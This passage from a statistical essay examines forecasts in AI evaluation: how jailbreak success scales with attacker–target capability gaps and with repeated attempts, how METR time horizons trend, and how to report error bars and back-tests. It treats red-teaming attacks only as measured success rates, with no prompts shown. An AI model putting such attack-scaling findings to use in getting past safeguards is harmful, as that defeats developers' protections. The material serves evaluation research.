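In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used this approach to forecast attack success. They had language models attack other language models in more than 500 attacker-target pairs. For each pair, they took the better of two attack methods on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured each model's ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and defined the capability gap as the logit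 of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's.

For most targets, the ASR was a sigmoid function of this gap. The median curve was logit(ASR) = 1.5·gap − 0.7, which gives an ASR of 33% when the two models are equally capable. Panfilov and colleagues used it to forecast how often a human attacker would succeed against more capable models, assuming the human would score 89.8% on the exam. The values in the table come from their formula.

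| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 62% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 33% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 14% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 1.3% |

The bottom half of the table depends on score differences near the exam's maximum, where a small change in score changes the logit greatly. If 2% of the official answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 98%, and the forecast could not fall below 3.6% however capable the models became. The experiment also provides little information about such low rates, because one success in 50 requests is already 2%.

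A curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted only to Qwen2.5 models predicted the results for newer commercial models well. This is a real test on new targets, but they fitted curves to several model families, and Qwen's generalized best. The median curve leaves out the three earliest Llama models, which resisted attacks far better than expected from their exam scores. Safety training can thus matter as much as general ability, and the forecast assumes that future developers will do about as much of it as the typical developer in the study.

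It also assumes that the attacker and the methods stay the same. Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger method shifts the curve but hardly changes its slope, and they acknowledge that a weak model trained specifically to attack could do much better than expected from its exam score. The study therefore supports the claim that these two attacks become less effective as the gap widens, but it gives much weaker support for the forecast about people, who can learn new methods and use AI models themselves.

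### Trends in time

METR avoids a fixed maximum by measuring ability in human working time, a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each task takes them. It then fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures against the logarithm of that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

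GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. Extending the logistic curve through these two values puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

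From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, but estimates for recent years show faster growth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole period, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a doubling time of about 129 days after 2023 from METR's corrected data, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

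| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 158 days | 5.0 times | 25 times |
| 129 days | 7.1 times | 51 times |
| 104 days | 11 times | 130 times |

The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with uncertainty in the human times and with the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 129 days, a factor of 2.3 would move the date of any milestone by about five months.

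An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. Scoring errors may also be concentrated on the longest tasks, as they were on the hardest jailbreak requests. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

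Even a correct slope in hours may not show steady progress in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were barely harder for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved at a constant rate would appear to move quickly through the first range and slow down in the second.

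The newest models are also too capable for the tests to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than three and a half doublings above the lower bound, or about 15 months of progress at 129 days per doubling. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

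METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks with a clear, checkable result remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Exponential, faster and slower

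Researchers disagree about which curve to extrapolate. METR fitted three curves to data on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. It rejected a sigmoid because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of a sigmoid gives little information about where it will level off.

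*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially? (2026)* disputes that capabilities are growing exponentially. It fits a sigmoid model to METR's data, gets a smaller error than METR's exponential, and predicts that capabilities will level off soon. But the errors were measured on the same data used to fit the curves, and the sigmoid model had more parameters, as the paper acknowledges. The smaller error is therefore weak evidence for a plateau, and no plateau had appeared in METR's data by November 2026.

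*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, used a curve that grows faster than an exponential. In one such curve, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 129 days and each one after it is 10% shorter, infinitely many doublings fit into 1,290 days, or about three and a half years. If each is 5% shorter, they take about seven years. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite therefore depends heavily on the small percentage by which each doubling time shrinks, which is very hard to estimate from noisy measurements.

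All of these curves start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in the next table. The values illustrate the formulas, and the 100-hour ceiling is hypothetical.

| Curve | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 210 days | 40 hours | 134 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 129 days | 85 hours | 606 hours |
| First doubling in 129 days, each 10% shorter | 107 hours | 2,900 hours |
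| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 hours | 49 hours | 87 hours |

After one year, the highest forecast is less than three times the lowest, a gap well within the uncertainty of the 12-hour starting point. After two years, the highest is 33 times the lowest. New measurements can therefore distinguish these curves soon, but only if they are much more precise than the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

A piecewise fit allows the growth rate to change at a particular date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence includes Anthropic's results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The index combines many benchmarks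 into one scale, so it can keep rising after individual tests reach their maximum.

If a researcher fitting a piecewise trend chooses the date of the break after looking at the data, chance alone will often produce a date at which the slope seems to change. The segment after the break is also short, so its slope, which determines the forecast, is uncertain.

### The case for simple trends

A simple exponential has only two parameters, so it cannot bend to fit the noise in a few recent models. It also needs no theory of why capabilities improve, and it gives definite predictions that can soon be checked against new releases. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes. At one doubling every 210 days, the horizon would reach 2 hours 13 minutes by early August, and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. ryan_greenblatt had seen more elaborate, fairly compelling arguments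 that it might reach 8 hours by then because developers were greatly expanding one form of training.

The close match was partly luck, because individual horizons are so uncertain, and the same trend soon proved too slow. In January 2026, when the best horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 to allow for recent acceleration, with an 80th percentile of 40. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result made the forecast look much too low. A doubling time of 129 days would have given 35 hours by the end of the year. The long-run average changed little when progress sped up. A fit to the shorter record would have reflected the change sooner, but with a noisier slope.

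Forum users made the opposite mistake with the faster curve. In August 2025, one commenter in tdo's thread called GPT-5's 80% time horizon strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027*, but one model's result was too little to settle the question either way. By November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that the acceleration METR had found was several months ahead of that scenario.

Comparing several trends is a partial safeguard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends checking whether independent measures of progress agree. But measures that depend on the same models and the same growth in compute can agree for years and then all stop following their trends when that growth changes.

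Trends are also weak evidence of abilities outside the tests behind them. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

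## How to report a fit and its uncertainty

An error bar describes how much a result would vary if someone repeated the experiment, so its meaning depends on what would change in the repetition. Resampling the recorded attempts on a fixed set of requests shows how much the result varies because the model's outputs are random, while resampling the requests shows how much it would vary across other requests of the same kind.

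### Luck in the attempts and luck in the requests

Hughes and colleagues measured a 78% success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meaning that 124 of 159 requests succeeded within 10,000 attempts. If another researcher repeated the experiment with 159 new requests from the same source, the success rate would have a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22/159), or 3.3 percentage points. The 95% interval is about ±6.4 points, or roughly 72% to 84%.

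That variation has two parts. Let F(N) be the failure rate after N attempts and K the number of requests. Two separate batches of N attempts on the same request both fail as often as one batch of 2N does, so the variance splits into

luck in the attempts: [F(N) − F(2N)]/K

luck in the requests: [F(2N) − F(N)²]/K

The fitted power law for this model (b = 0.31) predicts a success rate of about 82% after 20,000 attempts. At that rate, the attempts alone contribute a standard error of 3.0 percentage points, and the requests alone contribute 5.7. Their variances add, so the combined standard error is 6.4 points.

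The error bars in Hughes and colleagues' paper show one standard deviation across reshuffled attempts. They leave out the larger part of the uncertainty, and they understate the smaller part at the end of the curve. If a record stopped at its first success, reshuffling it can only move that success earlier. At 10,000 attempts, every reshuffling therefore gives the same 78%, and the error bar shrinks to zero.

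Whether the choice of requests adds error depends on the claim. Hughes and colleagues describe their forecasts as a way to anticipate risks on the HarmBench requests, and the choice of requests adds no error for that purpose. But they also write that the trends suggest the attack may eventually work on any request. That claim covers requests outside the set, so its reported uncertainty should be at least ±6.4 points.

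*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency, addresses the same problem for ordinary benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, it distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is valid for the wider population but gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed set. Likewise, a forecast for the same 159 requests should be reported with the smaller error from the attempts, not ±6.4 points.

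The summary also shows that an average score hides information needed for a success curve. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. On the first set, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second set, their scores differed less between questions, but their answers to each question varied more. If these scores were attack success rates at one attempt, success would rise more slowly with further attempts on the first set, because more of its requests would almost always be refused.

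Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common jailbreak data sets contain only 100 to 500 prompts and that few papers report any uncertainty. In their example, 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. At a success rate of 78%, a 95% interval of ±2 percentage points would require about 1,650 prompts. Making more attempts per prompt is no substitute for using more prompts, because it reduces only the random variation between attempts on the same prompt.

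One objection is that nobody drew the 159 requests at random from a larger population, so an interval for "other requests" has no literal meaning. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) answers this by treating test questions as if they came from an unseen larger population. This is an assumption, but the resulting error bar is more informative than one that ignores the uncertainty from the choice of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues also ask researchers to define the population, including which harmful goals it covers and under what conditions attackers work. Without that definition, a reader cannot tell which new requests the interval applies to.

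Even a correct sampling interval gives only a minimum for the total uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable software settings, varying details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, a range about as wide as the whole sampling interval around 78%. Resampling requests or attempts would not reveal this variation, because every resample uses the same settings.

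### Intervals for extrapolated values

A bootstrap can give an interval for a forecast if it repeats everything the researcher did, including choices that depended on the data. For a success curve, each round has four steps:

1. Draw as many requests as the original set contains, with replacement, and keep each request's complete record of attempts. The records already contain the luck in the attempts, so resampling the attempts as well would count it twice. If some requests are rewordings of one another, draw whole groups of them.
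2. Choose the cut-off again by the same rule. This can widen the interval considerably, as it did in Clauset and Woodard's study of terrorist attacks.
3. Refit the curve from several starting points and check that the fitting program has converged. The original Chinchilla intervals show how narrow the result can be if it has not.
4. Record the forecast itself, not only the exponent. The interval then includes the way errors in height and slope combine.

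The choice of starting points can affect a fit even with modern software. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, refitted the recovered Chinchilla data from a grid of 4,500 starting points and also from the originally published parameters. Starting from the published parameters nearly reproduced the published curve, although the grid found a better fit. A researcher who starts every new fit from an earlier estimate may therefore get nearly the same estimate back even when a better fit exists.

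The bootstrap can understate uncertainty at the end of the curve. If all 159 requests succeeded, every resample would also show 100% success, and the interval would have no width. The rule for zero events gives a more realistic limit of about 3/159, or 1.9%, on the share of similar requests that could still fail.

Feng and colleagues calculate an interval for SABER without resampling. They take the standard error of α from the beta-binomial likelihood and put both ends of its interval into the forecast:

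1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^(α ± z·SE)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The formula assumes that the success chances follow a Beta distribution, that attempts are independent, that there are enough requests for the error in α to be roughly normal, and that the measured success rate after n attempts is exact.

The last assumption makes the interval much too narrow for claims about new requests. In the earlier Beta example (α = 0.4, β = 4), suppose a researcher makes 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, and the standard error of α is 0.04. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 89.5%, and the formula gives an interval from 87% to 91%. Including uncertainty in the starting value widens the interval to about 84% to 93%. The two errors push the forecast in the same direction, because a sample with too many hard requests raises the measured failure rate and lowers the estimate of α.

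Feng and colleagues also print ± figures beside their forecasts, but these are the standard deviations of results from five draws of attempts from the same large pool. For random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, with a language model as the judge, the forecast was 82.5 ± 1.7% and the measured rate was 88.6%. In six of their 12 tests, the error was more than twice the ± figure. Luck in drawing the attempts cannot explain errors that large, so most of them probably come from the formula.

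The simplest way to allow for a wrong formula is to report a separate forecast and interval for every model the data do not rule out, as Clauset and Woodard did with their range of 11% to 35%. Averaging the forecasts hides why they differ. The three curves drawn earlier through the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet predict success rates of 93%, 92% and 84% after a million attempts. A reader given only their average, 90%, would not learn that the lowest forecast assumes some requests never succeed.

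Averaging the models can be reasonable when someone has to act on a single probability. The weights then need a justification, such as each model's record in earlier back-tests, and the interval has to cover the range of the models' disagreement. Equal weights also need a justification, because adding a third model that closely resembles one of the first two would shift the average without adding any evidence.

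Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far a fitted law can be extended. A cautious convention is to extrapolate by no more than the largest factor over which the formula has passed a back-test. For example, a fit to the first 1,000 attempts that correctly predicted the results at 10,000 has passed a tenfold test, which would support a forecast for 100,000 but not for ten million.

### The direction of past errors

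If a forecast of an attack's success is too high, a developer may spend money on unnecessary safeguards or delay a release. If it is too low, the developer may release a model that people can misuse. The second mistake is usually worse, but average absolute error weights the two equally.

SABER's 12 forecasts had an average absolute error of 1.66 points. On average, they were 1.43 points too low, so nearly all the error was in the dangerous direction. The Best-of-N forecasts were also too low where success was high, but someone who reads only "an average error of 4.4 points" would expect them to be too high as often as too low.

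If underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it, a decision-maker can use a higher percentile of the forecast. When each point of underestimation does nine times as much harm as a point of overestimation, the best single number is the 90th percentile, because 9/(9+1) = 0.9. In the Beta example, with uncertainty about the requests included, this would raise the forecast from the central value of 89.5% to about 92%. This works only if the distribution also accounts realistically for error in the formula.

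The researcher should still publish the central forecast, the interval and the signed errors separately. If the researcher adds an undisclosed safety margin and the developer adds another, nobody can tell how cautious the final number is. Readers also differ in how much overestimates and underestimates matter to them. Someone choosing which of two attacks to study further may care equally about both.

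### What to write down

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on how the performance of AI models changes with scale. Of these, 45 fitted a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Analysis code was available for 19, and model checkpoints or measured scores for 17. Most of the papers did not meaningfully validate their laws.

Details missing from a report can change the result. Li and colleagues varied fitting choices one at a time, and every one affected the fitted law. For example, leaving out their largest models greatly shifted the predicted best ratio of training text to model size. Their checklist covers the formula and its assumptions, and how researchers trained the models, collected the data, and fitted and checked the curve. They add that no known set of steps guarantees a good fit.

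The checklist was written for training curves, so it has no questions about judges or stopping rules. It also has no question about which rival formulas the researchers tried. The table adapts the checklist to repeated attempts.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Number and source of requests, and any filter | Removing requests that never succeeded in a pilot can raise the exponent by 1 |
| What counts as an attempt, the stopping rule and the share of distinct outputs | Stopping early or repeating the same output can flatten the curve |
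| The judge, and its false-flag rate on the hardest requests | False flags accumulate with every attempt |
| The exact quantity fitted, and whether the formula has a floor | −log ASR and the failure rate cannot both follow a power law |
| Range of attempts, and any points left out | The cut-off changes the exponent |
| Fitting method, weights and starting points | A program can stop before it reaches the best fit |
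| Rival formulas and the result of each comparison | A high R² does not rule them out |
| Range of the back-test, and its errors with their signs | Errors in one direction suggest a drifting exponent |
| What the bootstrap resampled | This determines which uncertainty the interval covers |
| Successes and attempts for each request | Other researchers can refit the curve |

The last item takes little effort to report. If every request receives the same number of attempts, readers can rebuild the curve from the success counts, so the researcher doesn't have to publish any harmful outputs. If the runs stop at the first success, readers also need to know at which attempt each run stopped and why.

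Official guidance covers the measurements better than the forecasts. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft with a section on analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union, built on that draft in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per question, and state how they combine the trials, for instance as pass@k. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages.

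The network's document does not cover adversarial testing or the interpretation of results, so it has no rules for extrapolating a jailbreak curve. Some of its advice still applies with changes. It recommends checking an automated judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, but a success curve also requires an extra sample from the hardest requests, as Biroli's audit showed.

It also tells evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on different data from those used for the final result, and calls ignoring this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". A back-test needs the same separation. If a researcher tries five formulas and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back attempts, those attempts become part of the fit. The network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and a draft of the report before testing the model. For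 a fitted curve, the plan should specify the formula, the alternatives to it, the rule for the cut-off and the held-back range, much as Feng and Frank did for their training curves.

### The same result, reported twice

An invented experiment shows the difference in practice. Its success rates follow the earlier Beta example, and one of the rival curves is the log-normal distribution that nearly matches it. A poor report might consist of one sentence:

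> Attack success follows a power law (R² = 0.999) and will reach 99.5 ± 0.1% after a million attempts.

The sentence leaves out that the data end at 100 attempts, so the forecast extends them by a factor of 10,000. It does not say what the ± covers or whether any other curve fits. A better report of the same result takes a short paragraph:

> We drew 300 requests at random from a pool of 2,000 and made 100 attempts on each, continuing even after a success. Reviewers read every output that the judge flagged. The attack succeeded on 9% of requests within one attempt, 41% within 10 and 74% within 100. We fitted a power law to −log ASR, and Beta and log-normal models to the success counts. A Vuong test did not distinguish the Beta from the log-normal (p = 0.4). When we fitted the power law to the first 10 attempts, its forecast for 100 was about two percentage points too low. For 1,000 attempts,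 the power law and the Beta model both predict 89% (95% interval 86–92%), and the log-normal predicts 94% (91–95%). We obtained the intervals by resampling whole requests and repeating each fit. They apply to other requests from the same pool, with the same model, attack and judge. We make no forecast beyond 1,000 attempts, because our back-test covered only a tenfold increase in attempts. At a million attempts, the power law would leave 0.5% of requests unbroken, the Beta model 0.7% and the log-normal 0.001%, and we cannot tell from our data which is right.
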